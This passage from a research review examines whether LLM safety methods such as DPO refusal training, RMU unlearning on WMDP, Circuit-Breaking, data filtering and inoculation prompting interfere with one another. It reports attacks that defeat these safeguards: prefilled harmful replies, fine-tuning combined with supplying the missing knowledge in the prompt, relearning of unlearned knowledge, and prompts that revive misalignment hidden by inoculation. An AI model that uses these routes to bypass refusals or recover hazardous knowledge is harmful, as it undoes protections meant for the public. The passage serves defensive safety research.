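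| Method applied to Zephyr-7B | WMDP biology (%) | WMDP cyber (%) | MMLU (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7 | 44.0 | 58.1 | 7.33 |
| RMU | 31.2 | 28.2 | 57.1 | 7.10 |
| SSD | 50.2 | 35.0 | 40.7 | 5.48 |
| SCRUB | 43.8 | 39.3 | 51.2 | 1.43 |
| LLMU | 59.5 | 39.5 | 44.7 | 1.00 |

RMU brought both WMDP scores close to the 25% expected from guessing and lowered MT-Bench by 0.23. To judge whether that is a lot, it helps to know how much DPO had added. Tunstall and colleagues measured 6.64 after the first training stage and 7.34 for the finished model. Their 7.34 almost matches Li and colleagues' 7.33, so the two teams' scores seem comparable. Treating chat quality as the thing to protect gives a rough equivalent of the Relative Regression Rate:

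$$\frac{7.33 - 7.10}{7.33 - 6.64} = \frac{0.23}{0.69} = 0.33 .$$

By this estimate, RMU reversed about a third of DPO's gain. The estimate uses the drop of 0.23 in Li and colleagues' table, but their text gives 0.13, which would make the share about a fifth.

Some of the drop may be unrelated to DPO. RMU also lowered MT-Bench by 0.06 on Yi-34B and by 0.13 on Mixtral-8x7B, so it may slightly reduce the quality of any chat model. Running RMU on Zephyr before DPO would separate the two causes, but Li and colleagues applied it only to the finished version.

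The older methods did far more damage than RMU and removed less of the hazardous knowledge. After SSD, Zephyr scored well below the 6.64 it had on MT-Bench before DPO, and after SCRUB and LLMU it could hardly hold a conversation. MMLU accuracy can miss this kind of damage. After SCRUB it fell by only seven points, while the MT-Bench score dropped almost to the bottom of the scale. MMLU was also the evidence against a general collapse in the TOFU-based experiments. The drops there were smaller, but SCRUB's result is a reason to check written answers as well.

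MT-Bench barely measures safety. Its 160 questions cover writing, roleplay, reasoning, maths, coding, extracting information, science and the humanities, so a model that had stopped refusing harmful requests altogether could still score 7.10.

### RMU combined with editing and compression

*Composable Interventions for Language Models* (Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of combined methods, also used WMDP. It tested 417 combinations drawn from ten methods: three for unlearning, including RMU; three for knowledge editing, which changes individual facts in a model; and four for compression, which reduces the resources needed to run it. The study did not include preference training. Most of the experiments used the base version of Llama-3-8B.

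They score each method on its own goal with a number $\kappa$ between 0 and 1, where 1 is best, and compare the two orders in which methods A and B can be applied:

$$\text{order-free error} = 1 - \max(\kappa_{A \to B},\ \kappa_{B \to A}),$$

$$\text{order sensitivity} = |\kappa_{A \to B} - \kappa_{B \to A}| .$$

Order-free error measures how far the better order falls short of a perfect score. The paper's formula uses min instead of max, but its description and results fit max. Order sensitivity is the gap between the two orders' scores. For WMDP, where lower accuracy is better, the order-free error appears to be the accuracy, so the best possible result is about 0.25.

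RMU brought WMDP accuracy down to 28% or 29% when combined, in the better order, with either of the two pruning methods or any of the three editing methods. The order made little difference in all but one case.

| Method combined with RMU | What the method does | Order sensitivity on WMDP |
|---|---|---|
| GPTQ | Compression: stores each weight in 4 bits | 0.18 |
| Fine-tuning | Edits facts | 0.04 |
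| Wanda | Compression: sets 25% of weights to zero | 0.03 |
| SparseGPT | Compression: sets 25% of weights to zero | 0.02 |
| AWQ | Compression: stores each weight in 4 bits | 0.01 |
| MEMIT | Edits facts | 0.01 |
| LoRA | Edits facts | 0.00 |

GPTQ's gap of 18 percentage points is large, given that RMU lowered Zephyr's WMDP accuracy by 24 points, averaged over biology and cybersecurity. AWQ also compresses weights to 4 bits but has almost no gap, so the size of the compressed weights can't fully explain the difference. Kolbeinsson and colleagues found that unlearning generally worked better before compression than after it. Li and colleagues suggested that a company could apply RMU just before serving a model, but if the company also compresses the model, it should probably run RMU first and then repeat the WMDP test on the compressed version.

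The editing results are more direct evidence on whether RMU undoes earlier training. Kolbeinsson and colleagues edited 50 facts at a time and checked whether the model gave the new answers. With RMU, the edit success score was at least 0.96 for all three editing methods, whether the editing came before or after the unlearning. Gradient difference, an unlearning method that lowers the probability of the forget text while training on ordinary text, was much more disruptive. When they combined it with fine-tuning edits, the score was 0.99 in one order and 0.32 in the other.

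So RMU can remove hazardous knowledge without disturbing small, unrelated edits to the same model. This is some evidence against the idea that it damages every earlier change. But refusals could be much easier to disturb than edits, because an edit changes the answer to one question, while refusal training has to work on thousands of different requests, many of them close to the topics that RMU scrambles.

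The results are also weak evidence that RMU's effect can survive other training. The evidence is weak because fine-tuning to edit facts took only 25 optimisation steps, compared with about 5,800 updates in Zephyr's DPO run.

### Low order sensitivity can hide a conflict

Order sensitivity compares two finished models, so it doesn't measure how much protection the second method removed. In the TOFU-based experiments on Llama-3.2-1B, the order sensitivity of the attack success rate for DPO and RMU would be 0.03, the same as for RMU and Wanda on WMDP, even though RMU had reversed 31% of DPO's improvement.

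A small gap can also mean that a combination fails in both orders. Gradient ascent, which trains a model to make the forget text less likely, had an order sensitivity of 0.00 on WMDP when combined with fine-tuning edits. The order-free error was 0.47, so the model still answered nearly half the questions correctly whichever method came first.

RRR, in turn, can fail to show that the second method barely works. A developer would do better to keep the scores used to calculate both measures: the score for each risk on the original model, after each method alone, and after both methods in each order.

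### Shared layers and unsuitable settings

Kolbeinsson and colleagues also tested whether RMU and MEMIT are compatible because they change different layers of the model. In the main experiments, they applied RMU at layer 3 of Llama-3-8B and MEMIT at layers 4–8. When they made both methods modify the same layers, order sensitivity fell from 0.01 to 0.00 on both WMDP and edit success. They conclude that the precision of the two methods matters more than keeping them in separate layers.

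That fits the activation analysis of DPO and RMU, where sharing layers was not a sign of conflict. Methods that change separate layers may still interfere with each other, because the residual stream carries the effects of any change RMU makes at layer 3 into layers 4–8.

RMU was also hard to tune. Most of the settings Kolbeinsson and colleagues tried on Llama-3-8B either left the model unaffected or badly damaged it, and they found no settings that worked on Yi-1.5-9B-Chat. This makes it more plausible that RMU failed on the DPO-trained Qwen2.5-7B in the TOFU-based experiments because its settings were unsuitable.

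The study's main findings held on Mistral-7B-Instruct and the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3-8B. Models like these usually refuse some harmful requests, so they would have been well suited to testing whether refusals were lost. But the study measured only knowledge edits and performance on WMDP and MMLU.

### The missing test of refusals

Later work has mostly used the same measures. *Defenses at Odds* (2026) added preference training to the study of combined methods, but took its forget set from TOFU. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) tests a newer unlearning method on Zephyr-7B with WMDP's own forget texts. It reports lower WMDP accuracy and slightly higher MMLU accuracy than RMU, but these scores don't show what happened to refusals.

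Researchers who use both DPO and RMU on WMDP have tended to treat them as alternatives. Huu-Tien and colleagues, for example, list both as ways to unlearn. Dang and colleagues compared DPO-based unlearning with RMU and found that both left hazardous knowledge recoverable. These comparisons don't show what happens when one method is applied after the other.

A limited search of research papers found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that applied safety DPO and WMDP unlearning to the same model, one after the other. The search didn't cover developers' own disclosures, so it can't show whether any company uses both.

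The closest evidence is informal. *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that an RMU-trained model, apparently a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and a model unlearned with another method both refused less often than the original. This would be expected if removing hazardous knowledge weakened refusals, but the models may have sometimes produced gibberish instead of refusing, rather than harmful answers.

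### Why hazardous knowledge could change the result

A question about a TOFU author is harmless, so there is no reason to use DPO to train the model to refuse it. When the knowledge is hazardous, the model can learn to refuse a request through DPO and to answer the same request with noise through RMU. Losing the refusal would matter mainly if someone later restored the knowledge.

Refusals may be most likely to fail on harmful requests that share words with the forget set but need no specialist knowledge, such as a request for a hoax letter that mentions a pathogen. These shared words can trigger RMU's disturbance, and if it is strong enough to stop a refusal but too weak to produce gibberish, the model will write the letter.

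One reason to expect more interference than with TOFU is that the model's activations on the forget texts may have a larger component along the refusal direction for RMU to erase. This component is probably larger for papers on viral genetics than for biographies of invented authors, especially after DPO has taught the model to treat questions on the subject as dangerous. A researcher could check this before unlearning by running the DPO-trained model on both forget sets and comparing the activations along the refusal direction.

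RMU also has to generalise further on WMDP than on TOFU. TOFU's forget set consists of the question-and-answer pairs used in the evaluation. Li and colleagues trained on papers and code, without access to the WMDP questions, because they wanted a method that could remove a whole area of knowledge from limited samples. An update that carries over from a research paper to an exam question may also carry over to a user's request.

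The editing results suggest the opposite, since RMU left unrelated facts almost unchanged. It's hard to say which consideration matters more without an experiment.

### An experiment that could settle it

Most of the materials for such an experiment are public. Tunstall and colleagues released Zephyr's models, data and training code, and Li and colleagues released WMDP and the code for RMU. The DPO stage would still need red-teaming examples, which are prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. Tunstall and colleagues think adding them would probably make Zephyr safer.

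The experiment would start from Zephyr before DPO and apply safety DPO and RMU separately and in both orders. Training on two versions of the preference data, one with biology and cybersecurity requests and one without, would show whether overlap with the forget set matters. The test should record whether each answer is a refusal, harmful help or incoherent text, because a single score can't separate these outcomes.

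Computing time is unlikely to be the obstacle. Tunstall and colleagues' training runs typically took two to four hours on 16 A100 graphics processors, or 32 to 64 processor-hours each. Testing both orders three times with each version of the data would take 12 DPO runs and fewer than 800 processor-hours. RMU would add little time, since it updates only three layers for a few hundred steps.

The test would need more prompts than the 404 in the TOFU-based experiments. If attacks succeed about half the time and each prompt gives one independent answer, an 80% chance of detecting a five-point rise in the success rate, at the usual 5% significance level, would require roughly 1,600 prompts per model. Using the same prompts before and after unlearning would probably reduce that number. But requests for the removed knowledge, requests that only share words with the forget set, and harmful requests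 on other subjects would each need a large enough sample.

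## Combinations of safety methods that hold up

Researchers have combined safety methods by training refusals and unlearning in a single objective, adding a safeguard similar to RMU to models that had seen little hazardous text, and stacking several rounds of unlearning. They report that these combinations resist at least some attacks better than the usual alternatives. In each case, either the later training still includes the earlier goal, or the earlier protection is a gap in the model's knowledge that later training can't fill without the missing data. DPO followed by RMU has neither advantage, because RMU doesn't train for DPO's goal and DPO's protection isn't a gap in knowledge.

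### Refusal and unlearning in one objective

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, argue that DPO is poorly suited to teaching refusals. Because its gradient shrinks as the margin between the preferred and rejected answers grows, learning can slow to almost nothing before the refusal itself becomes likely. DPO also has no term for answers outside its training pairs, so it might raise the probability of a third answer and lower that of the refusal.

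Their alternative is Dual-Objective Optimization for Refusal (DOOR). With $y_w$ for the safe answer and $y_l$ for the unsafe one, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DOOR}} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x \oplus y_{l,<k}) - \frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\left(-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

The first term makes the refusal more likely. Its input, $x \oplus y_{l,<k}$, is the prompt followed by a random number of tokens from the start of the unsafe answer. This trains the model to refuse after it has started to comply. The second term applies the NPO loss to the unsafe answers.

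Unlike RMU, DOOR's unlearning term sets no target for activations, and it makes the model forget harmful answers to particular prompts rather than a body of technical writing.

The difference from DPO shows up in the gradient. Leaving out the added opening tokens, each example moves the weights in the direction

$$-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DOOR}} = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - w\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x), \qquad w = \frac{2r^\beta}{1+r^\beta},$$

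where $r$ is the unsafe answer's current probability divided by its probability under the reference model. (Zhao and colleagues' version omits the factor of 2.) The weight $w$ starts at 1 and falls towards 0 as the unsafe answer becomes rarer, but the weight on the refusal stays at 1. The pressure to refuse eases only when the refusal itself is close to certain. In DPO, a single factor shrinks both parts together.

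This could matter for a model that has already been through RMU. In the second section's invented example, RMU left a refusal with a log-probability of −300, and DPO lost most of its gradient after raising it to −290. DOOR's refusal term would still be 290, so training would keep raising the refusal's probability. But Zhao and colleagues started from ordinary models, so this remains a prediction.

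The researchers trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B for ten passes over harmful prompts with safe and unsafe answers, mixed with ordinary instructions to preserve general ability. The loss on the ordinary data had four times the weight of the safety loss. For comparison, they trained the same models with DPO, with NPO alone and with refusal training alone. They ran DPO both with and without the partial unsafe answers, which helps separate the benefit of the new loss from that of the extra data.

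In Zhao and colleagues' main test, an attacker writes the first 3 to 25 tokens of a harmful reply and lets the model continue. They report low attack success for DOOR at every length, on both models. They also report better resistance to attacks spread over several turns and to automatically generated suffixes. A variant called W-DOOR gives more weight to tokens that matter for refusing, such as "Sorry" or "However". It finds them by checking which tokens are much more likely under a safety-trained model than under the reference model. That safety-trained model can come from DPO, so DPO is still useful for finding these tokens.

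Training on the unlearning and refusal losses together avoids the problem of which to apply first. If the unlearning term weakened refusals, the refusal loss would rise, and later updates would counteract the change. When a developer runs RMU after DPO, RMU's loss has no term that makes this correction.

DOOR combines two goals that are unusually easy to reconcile, because making a harmful answer less likely is nearly the same task as making a refusal to the same prompt more likely. In Meng and colleagues' experiments, NPO made Gemma-2B less safe whether or not DPO had come first, but there NPO was used to remove facts about invented authors. DOOR succeeded with NPO on a model of the same family and size, which could be because it trains the refusal and unlearning terms together or because it uses harmful answers as the forget set. Training refusals jointly with RMU on WMDP's biology papers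 would be a harder test.

### Alignment pretraining and inoculation prompting

Methods can also be compatible when developers apply them at very different times. In alignment pretraining, developers choose pretraining text to try to give a model good tendencies before any fine-tuning. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes using synthetic documents about an AI that faces a difficult choice, including some in which it takes the aligned action.

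Inoculation prompting comes later and deals with fine-tuning data that would teach a bad habit. The developer adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the habit, then leaves it out when people use the model. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, give the example of code that cheats on its tests. The training prompts include an instruction to hard-code a solution that passes, so training puts less pressure on the model to learn to cheat without being told to. A separate paper with the same main title describes a toy case in which every training answer was in Spanish and capital letters. After training with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in English but kept the capitals.

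*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* tested the two methods together on three models with 6.9 billion parameters, two with alignment pretraining and a baseline without it. The target was emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful or incorrect answers makes a model misbehave much more broadly. The three models gave misaligned answers 6.6% to 7.3% of the time without inoculation and 0.2% to 0.3% of the time with a strong inoculation prompt.

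To check for interference, the study used an equivalence test. An ordinary significance test starts by assuming that there is no difference, so a small experiment can fail to find a difference simply because it is small. An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption. Let $\delta$ be inoculation's effect on an alignment-pretrained model minus its effect on the baseline, in percentage points. The test has two null hypotheses,

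$$\delta \le -3 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \delta \ge 3,$$

and the researchers can conclude that the effects match to within 3 points only if the data reject both. They did so for inoculation prompts of three different strengths.

This is better evidence of compatibility than merely failing to detect a conflict. Still, a 3-point margin is wide when the whole effect is about 7 points. The two effects would have counted as equivalent even if inoculation had removed 7 points of misalignment from one model and 4.5 from another. The rates reported for the strong prompt imply a much smaller difference between the reductions, at most about 0.8 points.

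The experiment also tests only one way for a pair of methods to fail. It shows that alignment pretraining did not make inoculation less effective. It provides little evidence on whether inoculation undid alignment pretraining, because the alignment-pretrained models were about as prone to emergent misalignment as the baseline before inoculation, so there was hardly any protection on that measure to remove. A test for a defence conflict would need to measure a behaviour that alignment pretraining had clearly improved, both before and after the inoculated fine-tuning.

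Inoculation may also hide a behaviour without removing it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned models in a way that taught them to identify as Hitler. With one inoculation prompt used during training, the models never did so without a system prompt, but they did so 90% of the time when the inoculation prompt was restored. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), prompts revived a suppressed behaviour best when their activations were closest to those of the inoculation context. The study of the combined methods found that some protection remained even with the inoculation prompt present, so the amount of hidden behaviour probably depends on the setup. A test that uses only ordinary prompts could therefore miss some of the misalignment.

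### Filtering the data before adding a safeguard

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) combined methods that are closer to the pair of DPO and RMU. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, after removing documents that might teach readers about biological threats. Their stronger filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main training set, dropping those that contained at least two terms from a blocklist. A weaker version passed some of the flagged documents to a small classifier and kept those classified as harmless.

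Some of the models then received a second safeguard called Circuit-Breaking. Like RMU, it aims to scramble the model's processing of a topic, but RMU pulls harmful activations to one fixed point, while Circuit-Breaking only moves them away from where they started. It trains small add-on matrices at six layers, which turn the activations on harmful text until they are at right angles to the original ones and leave the activations on harmless text unchanged.

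Data filtering and Circuit-Breaking each compensated for weaknesses in the other. A filtered model lacks hazardous knowledge but can still use it if someone supplies it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers. Filtered models did well when they could read the abstract, but filtered models with Circuit-Breaking did not. Adding Circuit-Breaking also improved resistance to prompts with worked examples and to direct tampering with activations, without making the other results noticeably worse.

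Filtering survived later training much better than Circuit-Breaking did. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia text, Circuit-Breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on biological threats did not change. The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of training on text about those threats, over ten times more than earlier safeguards had.

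Feature cancellation is a plausible explanation. Circuit-Breaking relies on a change to the activations that later training can reverse, even by accident. Undoing filtering requires teaching the model the missing facts, and neither Wikipedia articles nor preference data about insults and scams contain many of them.

The Wikipedia result also complicates the earlier evidence that unrelated training, including DPO, leaves unlearned knowledge suppressed. O'Brien and colleagues used a different safeguard and a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$, 20 times the rate in Meng and colleagues' DPO runs. The earlier results may hold only for fairly gentle training, so unlearned knowledge may not stay suppressed after a long or aggressive round of DPO.

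None of the combinations withstood an attack that used fine-tuning and also supplied the missing information in the prompt. Fine-tuning can disable Circuit-Breaking, and the supplied text replaces what the filtering removed. The attacker exploits a separate weakness in each safeguard rather than one they share.

Adding another method at the same stage did not always help either. O'Brien and colleagues mixed deliberately incorrect documents about biological threats into the last part of pretraining, expecting false information to protect the model better than missing information. They found no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and the documents often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit shortcuts in the questions. Such shortcuts are a problem with WMDP, where always picking the longest answer gets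 46% of the biology questions right, so O'Brien and colleagues relied on subsets of the questions that were harder to guess.

Filtering can't replace refusal training. O'Brien and colleagues note that earlier attempts to filter out toxic or generally harmful text sometimes left models less robust to attacks. They suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small number of documents, but not for tendencies such as a willingness to comply with harmful requests. A developer would still need something like DPO to train the model to refuse those requests. Their models had no instruction tuning, so the experiments don't show how filtering, Circuit-Breaking and preference training would interact.

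### Several barriers instead of one

Even when two protections both survive training, a single later change could remove both. In *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of failure within unlearning. Earlier work had found that retraining an unlearned model on some of the forgotten facts also brings back others that were not in the new training data. They propose that ordinary unlearning leaves the knowledge in place and adds a single inhibiting mechanism that suppresses the whole forget set, so retraining on any part of the set switches off the mechanism and brings all of it back.

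Their method, Layered Unlearning, tries to create several inhibitors. It splits the forget set into parts $F_1, \dots, F_k$ and works in stages. If $U$ is any unlearning method that takes a model, a forget set and a retain set, and $R$ is the usual retain set, then stage $i$ produces the weights

$$\theta_i = U\big(\theta_{i-1},\; F_1 \cup \dots \cup F_i,\; R \cup F_{i+1} \cup \dots \cup F_k\big).$$

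Suppose the knowledge to be removed is split into two parts, A and B. The model is first trained to forget A while remembering B, which forces it to suppress A in a way that leaves B intact. It is then trained to forget both. Later retraining on B should switch off whatever suppresses B, but the mechanism that suppresses only A should keep working.

Qian and colleagues first tried this on two toy problems. In one, a simple classifier learned to recognise clusters of points on a plane. In the other, a one-layer transformer learned which of three tokens tends to follow another. The table shows how much performance returned on the part left out of the retraining data, averaged over ten runs.

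| Toy problem | Retrained on | Tested on | After ordinary unlearning | After Layered Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters of points | B | A | 0.93 | 0.30 |
| Clusters of points | A | B | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Token sequences | B | A | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Token sequences | A | B | 0.78 | 0.53 |

Before retraining, scores were about 0.01 on the clusters and 0.33 on the token sequences. On the clusters, layering protected A strongly but did not protect B. This fits the idea of inhibitors if the second stage created one inhibitor covering both parts, because retraining on A would then switch it off and release B. On the token sequences, layering gave only partial protection, but it did so in both directions.

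Qian and colleagues then applied layering to Zephyr-7B, using RMU as the unlearning step and WMDP among the forget sets. Layering made RMU more resistant to retraining, again mostly in one direction. Retraining on the last part of the forget set recovered less of the first part than retraining on the first part recovered of the last. An unlearning method related to NPO improved less, but more evenly in the two directions. A stronger form of retraining reduced the benefit without removing it, so layering makes recovery harder but doesn't prevent it.

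These results support the idea of a shared inhibitor but don't establish it in large models. Qian and colleagues inferred the inhibitors in Zephyr from what came back after retraining. In the small transformer, they swapped parts between models and found that the attention components were essential for the extra resistance, but they did not fully explain why.

If the idea is right, the number of separate mechanisms matters more than the number of safety methods. DPO and RMU probably create different mechanisms because their losses are so different, but neither loss requires this. A developer could test for separate mechanisms by fine-tuning the finished model on harmless data and checking whether the refusals and the unlearning fail at about the same point.

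Layered Unlearning also shows that RMU can be run several times in sequence without later runs undoing earlier ones. Each stage's forget set includes the data from earlier stages, so every run reinforces the earlier unlearning. When RMU follows DPO, the RMU training does not reinforce what DPO taught.

### A rule for predicting conflicts

It would be useful to know whether two methods conflict before training anything. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, offer a rule for this. They distinguish between defences that change the training data, defences that change the training itself, and defences that act on the finished model. For two defences in a given order, the rule is:

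1. If both act at the same stage, they conflict when the later one makes a global change, such as altering the model's weights or transforming every training example. If the later one changes only particular examples or outputs, or nothing at all, they are compatible.
2. If they act at different stages, they conflict only when the earlier one makes use of a weakness that the later one removes.

A model's owner can watermark it by planting a backdoor, so that its response to a secret pattern proves where the model came from. A defence against backdoors applied later would remove the watermark.

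Duddu and colleagues tested the rule on eight pairs of defences from earlier research, and it was right for seven. They then trained small image classifiers with 30 new pairs, repeating each experiment five times, and the rule was right for 27. Because most of the new pairs were compatible, they also report balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on compatible and conflicting pairs. It was 81%, and it rose to 86% when better settings made one apparently conflicting pair work together. A simpler rule, which treats defences as compatible whenever they act at different stages, scored 36%.

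DPO and RMU both change training and alter the model's weights. RMU edits only three layers, but under the rule, any change to the model itself is global. The rule therefore predicts a conflict in both orders on every model. By Meng and colleagues' definition, RMU conflicted with an earlier DPO on three of six models, and DPO conflicted with an earlier RMU on two of six. The prediction was right in 5 of 12 cases.

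The rule would have warned a developer about Llama-1B, but it would not have predicted that the outcome depends on the order or the model. Under the rule, order can matter when one defence makes a global change and the other a local one, but two global changes get the same answer in either order. The rule doesn't take the model into account, so it can't give different answers for Llama-1B and Qwen-7B. It also predicts only whether there is a conflict, not how severe it is, and most of the damage in these five cases was tiny.

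The prediction also depends on how one defines the stages, because Duddu and colleagues designed the rule around a single training run and language models go through several. A developer might reasonably say that RMU acts on a finished model, since it comes after all other training. The rule would then predict that RMU is compatible with earlier DPO, because DPO doesn't make use of a weakness that RMU removes. Similarly, if pretraining and fine-tuning count as different stages, the rule correctly predicts that inoculation prompting is compatible with alignment pretraining. If they count as one stage, the rule would predict a conflict, because both methods change training data and inoculation can alter every fine-tuning example.

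Their experiments do not directly test the part of the rule that covers DPO and RMU. They left out all ten pairs in which both defences change training, and none of the 30 pairs they tested had a later global change at the same stage. They expect a conflict there because of catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of new training to overwrite what a model learned before. This is sensible, but Meng and colleagues' results suggest that it is often too pessimistic.

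One case the rule got wrong resembles DPO followed by RMU more closely than the cases it got right. Duddu and colleagues trained classifiers to resist slightly altered images, then removed some weights to get rid of backdoors. Under the rule, the two defences should have been compatible because they act at different stages. But accuracy on altered images fell from 77% to 46% on one dataset and from 37% to zero on the other, and changing the settings did not help. They suspect that the resistance and the backdoors depended on some of the same weights, so removing the backdoors damaged the resistance.

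If they are right, the stage at which a method acts only roughly predicts what it will disturb. A rule that could distinguish Llama-1B from Qwen-7B would need a measurement from each model, such as how far a short trial run of RMU moves its activations on harmful requests.

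## Keeping the first protection in place while training the second

A developer who can't predict whether two methods will conflict can still try to protect the first while training the second. Meng and colleagues propose a penalty, Conflict-Triggered Directional Retention (CTDR), that discourages the second method from reversing the activation shifts the first relied on. In all six conflicts they tested, the earlier protection ended up at least as strong as it was before the second round of training. Another study with Meng as first author addressed a related problem by freezing the weights of 52 to 165 neurons.

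Both remedies worked in these tests, but the reason is less clear. Neither study compared its remedy with the simpler option of mixing some of the first method's data into the second round of training.

### A penalty that acts only on reversals

CTDR starts from the model after the first method, $M_1$, and adds a term to the second method's loss. The term needs a set of anchors, which are prompts that test the first risk. For DPO→RMU, they are harmful requests. As in the formula for RDC, $a_\ell(x)$ and $b_\ell(x;\theta)$ are the first and second methods' shifts of anchor $x$ along the first method's risk direction. The loss on a batch $B$ of anchors is

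$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{second}}(\theta) + \lambda \sum_{\ell \in K_1} w_\ell\, \frac{\sum_{x \in B}\big[-a_\ell(x)\,b_\ell(x;\theta)\big]_+^2}{\sum_{x \in B} a_\ell(x)^2 + \epsilon},$$

where $K_1$ is the set of layers that supported the first method, $[z]_+$ equals $z$ when $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise, and $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$ prevents division by zero.

Suppose DPO moved a harmful request by $a = 3$. If RMU moves it another 1 in the same direction ($b = 1$), $-ab$ is negative and the penalty is zero. If RMU moves it back by 2 ($b = -2$), $-ab$ is 6, and the penalty is $6^2 / a^2 = 36 / 9 = 4$, the square of the reversal. Over a batch, the penalty is an average of these squares weighted by $a^2$, so the prompts that DPO moved furthest count most. Small reversals are penalized very little, but the reversal of 5.1 in the previous worked example would give a penalty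 of 26.

At each layer, the penalty limits only one component of an activation with about 2,048 entries, and only when that component moves backwards.

Each layer's weight $w_\ell$ is its share of the total rise in the risk proxy during the restoration test, so a layer with a rise of 0.3 would have three times the weight of one with a rise of 0.1. For DPO on Llama-1B, the penalty covers all seven supporting layers, including the five that RMU doesn't share.

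They used $\lambda = 1$ in all six cases. The penalty is measured in squared activation units, as RMU's loss is, while NPO's loss depends on probabilities. The same $\lambda$ can therefore constrain training strongly for one pair of methods and weakly for another. One value worked in every case, which is encouraging, but they report no others.

To use CTDR, a developer needs the anchors and copies of the model from before and after the first method was applied. Someone who uses unlearning to remove facts from another company's chat model may never have had the version from before safety training.

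### Results on six conflicts

Meng and colleagues chose the five strongest conflicts and one weak one from their activation analysis. The gain in the table is how much the second method reduced the risk it targets.

| Model | Composition | RRR, ordinary training | RRR with CTDR | Second method's gain, ordinary | Gain with CTDR | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1B | DPO→RMU | 0.310 | −0.053 | 0.636 | 0.633 | 99.5% |
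| Llama-1B | DPO→NPO | 0.228 | −0.434 | 0.645 | 0.631 | 97.8% |
| Gemma-2B | DPO→NPO | 0.697 | 0.000 | 0.925 | 0.896 | 96.9% |
| Gemma-7B | CAT→NPO | 0.222 | −0.439 | 0.112 | 0.112 | 100.0% |
| Qwen-7B | NPO→CAT | 0.045 | 0.000 | 0.638 | 0.641 | 100.5% |
| Qwen-7B | Unbias→CAT | 0.526 | −0.077 | 0.687 | 0.693 | 100.9% |

For DPO→RMU on Llama-1B, an RRR of −0.053 means that the attack success rate ended at about 0.457 with CTDR, compared with 0.525 after ordinary RMU, or roughly 27 fewer successful attacks across the 404 prompts. Extraction strength was only slightly worse, at about 0.068 instead of 0.066. The attack success rate with CTDR was also well below the 0.555 that resulted from training in the opposite order.

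The penalty does not explain the negative values, because it is zero whenever the two shifts agree and gives no reward for going beyond the first method's protection. One likely source is the second method's own effect on safety, which the score tables show for models with no earlier safety training. The next table compares how much the second method changed the attack success rate in each setting. The CTDR figures are calculated from the RRR values.

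| Model | Second method | Applied alone | After the first method | After the first method, with CTDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1B | RMU, after DPO | −0.015 | +0.058 | −0.010 |
| Llama-1B | NPO, after DPO | −0.111 | +0.043 | −0.081 |
| Gemma-7B | NPO, after CAT | −0.138 | +0.082 | −0.162 |
| Gemma-2B | NPO, after DPO | +0.239 | +0.114 | 0.000 |

In the first three rows, the second method had about the same effect with CTDR as it had on the original model. This is the expected result if CTDR removed the interference between the methods without otherwise changing the second method's effect.

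Gemma-2B doesn't fit this pattern. NPO makes that model less safe with or without DPO, so CTDR must have blocked some harm other than the undoing of DPO. The RRR of 0.000 is also surprisingly exact. A change of 0.001 in the attack success rate would have moved it to 0.006, so another training run would probably give a different figure.

The case with no shared layers may be the most informative of the six. Unbias relied on layers 5–10 of Qwen-7B, and CAT relied on none of them. CTDR still applied because it uses all of the first method's layers. Ordinary CAT raised the bias score from 0.032 to 0.170, but with CTDR the score ended at about 0.012. This conflict is also more dependable than DPO→RMU, because in the score tables CAT after Unbias weakened the earlier protection on all six models, with RRRs from 0.30 to 0.72. CTDR was therefore probably preventing a real effect here.

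Chance is a bigger worry for the other cases. Each figure comes from one training run, and Meng and colleagues picked these cases because their RRRs were positive. A second run of an unusually bad case will tend to look better even if nothing has changed. Between the two versions of their study, 17 of 56 conflicts disappeared without any penalty. If each of the six cases had the same 30% chance of disappearing, all six would disappear less than once in a thousand times. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole table, though it could plausibly explain any single row, including DPO→RMU.

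The anchors come from the development part of the evaluation data, and Meng and colleagues do not say whether they excluded those prompts when calculating RRR. If they included them, some of the improvement may not carry over to new prompts.

### Does the result support cancellation?

CTDR limits one kind of movement and leaves the model otherwise free to change. If refusals had failed for some unrelated reason, limiting that movement shouldn't have helped much. The result makes feature cancellation more plausible than the negative RDCs alone did, because it comes from changing the training and not just from measuring the outcome.

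But the penalty could also have worked by holding many other components in place, since its gradient changes the same weights that handle every other aspect of a harmful request. The Gemma-2B results give some reason to suspect this. NPO had reversed just 5% of DPO's shift at the one layer they share, yet CTDR prevented the entire loss of protection. Either the penalty stopped larger reversals at DPO's other three layers, or it protected refusals in some other way. Measuring RDC at all four layers, with and without the penalty, would help distinguish these explanations, but the published CTDR results include only RRR and the second method's gain.

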